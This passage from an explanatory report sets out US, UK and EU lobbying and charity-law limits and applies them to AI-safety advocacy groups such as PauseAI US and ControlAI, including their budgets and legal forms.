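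A charity can't get around its lobbying limit by giving money to a 501(c)(4). If it gives $25,000 to a group that spends $5,000 on grassroots lobbying and $25,000 on direct lobbying, it must count $5,000 of the grant as its own grassroots lobbying and the other $20,000 as its own direct lobbying. The charity can avoid this by restricting the grant to a charitable project that involves no lobbying and keeping records to prove it.

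Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face tighter rules. They must pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, or fund the non-lobbying part of a project. If a lobby day costs $50,000 and $20,000 of that is lobbying, a foundation can normally give up to $30,000. 501(c)(4)s have the most freedom to lobby but are among the hardest groups for foundations to support, because a foundation can fund only their charitable work, not their lobbying, and must supervise the grant.

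A 501(c)(3) can't support or oppose candidates for office, and may lose its tax exemption if it does. A volunteer at its lobby day can tell a senator that she will vote for someone else, since that is her own decision, but the charity shouldn't put that threat in her script.

The Treasury treats voters as the legislature for ballot measures, so a charity that urges people to vote for one is doing direct lobbying, which has the higher limit. PauseAI US reported working with the law professor Gabriel Weil on a possible 2026 ballot measure about AI developers' liability. Such a measure becomes specific legislation when campaigners begin collecting signatures.

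### Registering as a lobbyist

Tax limits are separate from the rules on registering as a lobbyist. Unpaid volunteers don't have to register with Congress, because federal law counts only paid people as lobbyists. An organisation has to register if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 of income from one client. Registration is due within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one lobbying contact, or within 45 days of that person's second contact if that comes sooner.

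The disclosure law covers requests about government policy as well as legislation. An employee who spends all week asking offices to support a treaty may therefore count as a lobbyist, even if the charity has used none of its lobbying allowance. Paying volunteers a stipend is also risky, because someone who only lobbies for an organisation would exceed the one-fifth threshold for time spent lobbying.

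States set their own thresholds. In New York, an organisation or lobbyist generally has to register if it expects lobbying pay and expenses to exceed $5,000 a year. In California, an outside lobbyist meets the threshold by earning $2,000 in a month for direct contact with officials, not counting reasonable travel expenses, and an employee meets it by spending a third of their paid time in a month on that contact. California also requires reports from organisations that employ no lobbyist but spend $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions.

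Foreign groups also have to consider the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which can apply to anyone in the United States who tries to influence policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign organisation, even if the organisation is private and the person is unpaid. An American who reads a Dutch group's lobbying guide and decides to visit a senator isn't its agent, but one who goes because the group asked them to speak for it might be. The act has several exemptions, including one for many lobbyists who have registered with Congress and whose work doesn't mainly benefit a foreign government or political party. Even so, a foreign group should get legal advice before it sends Americans to the Capitol.

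### Britain and the European Union

British charities have no spending formula like the American one. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's guidance (CC9) allows a charity to campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purpose. But changing the law can't be the charity's purpose, political activity can't become its only activity, and the charity can't support a political party. In 1981, the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International, partly because it aimed to change other countries' laws and government decisions.

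An educational charity can work on AI safety under these rules. The Charity Commission's *Safe AI London Ltd* register entry gives the charity's purpose as advancing education in AI safety for the public benefit. The charity could reasonably ask MPs to fund university courses on the subject. A group that exists to obtain an international ban on superintelligence would probably fail the test, because that purpose is political. PauseAI UK would face a similar problem if it applied to be a charity, because it campaigns for a treaty and a liability law.

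The Lobbying Act of 2014 hardly affects constituent meetings. It requires consultant lobbyists to register if clients pay them to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants. This requirement doesn't cover volunteers, a campaign's own employees or contact with backbench MPs. The Act's other main rules apply to campaigning before elections. An organisation must register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 across the UK on activity that could reasonably be seen as intended to influence how people vote. An ordinary meeting about AI policy wouldn't count, but leaflets telling voters which candidates had refused to sign a pledge could.

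The EU's Transparency Register covers organisations that try to influence EU policy. The European Parliament's rules encourage MEPs to meet only registered lobbyists, and require MEPs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. People who act in a strictly personal capacity, and not in association with others, don't need to register, so a volunteer who writes to an MEP on their own is exempt. An organisation that brings thirty volunteers to Brussels should register before requesting meetings.

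### How the AI groups are set up

| Organisation | Legal form | Effect on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | US 501(c)(3) charity | Limited lobbying and no election campaigning |
| PauseAI | Dutch foundation with charitable tax status | Needs care if it directs lobbying in the US |
| ControlAI in the US | 501(c)(4) | No limit on lobbying |
| ControlAI in the UK | Company limited by guarantee | No charity-law limit unless it is also a charity |
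| Encode | US corporation that files federal lobbying reports | Has to disclose its lobbying spending |

A lobbying report from Encode AI (2025) lists $50,000 of expenses, more than three times the quarterly threshold for registration. The report doesn't show whether Encode is a charity, since charities and 501(c)(4)s both have to register. A charity could draft bills, as ControlAI does, but would have to count the cost of promoting them toward its lobbying limit.

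PauseAI is a foundation, Stichting PauseAI, founded in February 2024. Its *Legal Information* says the foundation expects to make small grants to volunteers who organise events or create content. PauseAI US told a donor that it was a separate legal entity from PauseAI, particularly because it lobbies and has to follow American law closely. Before PauseAI US got its own charitable status, it raised money through Manifund, a charity that accepted donations on its behalf for a 5% fee.

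Lucido Data, which republishes charities' tax filings, reports that PauseAI US spent $249,000 in 2024. If all of that qualified and the group had chosen the spending test, it could have spent $49,800 on lobbying, including $12,450 on grassroots lobbying. For 2025, it planned to spend just under $300,000, including $260,000 on salaries. It had three full-time employees, so the average salary was about $87,000. The lobbying limit would have been about $59,000, so the group couldn't have paid one employee the average salary to lobby full time for particular bills without exceeding it.

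This helps explain why PauseAI US is selective about the bills it supports. One PauseCon participant understood that the group had judged the AI Risk Evaluation Act good enough to endorse with its limited lobbying budget. The spending test doesn't limit how many bills a charity can support, and an endorsement itself costs very little. The main expense is the staff time needed to promote each bill, train volunteers and follow up with offices.

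PauseAI US's habit of asking for a treaty first also has an advantage under the rules, since it probably uses none of the group's lobbying allowance while nobody is negotiating a treaty. But the group gives a strategic reason for that choice, and nothing shows that tax law influenced it.

Phone campaigns could use up the grassroots allowance much faster. PauseAI US has been raising $10,000 for two years of software that connects supporters to their representatives and records the calls. The annual cost of $5,000 would take up about 40% of the 2024 grassroots limit if the group used the software only to get non-members to call about particular bills. Spending on calls by members would count towards the higher limit instead, so the group has a reason to keep good records of who has donated or volunteered.

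The spending test doesn't count unpaid time, so a charity can organise far more lobbying with volunteers than it could pay employees to do. ControlAI doesn't have this reason to prefer volunteers in the United States, where its paid staff hold the briefings. It also uses paid staff for briefings in Britain and Canada, where American tax law isn't the constraint, so its choice probably depends more on what it thinks works.
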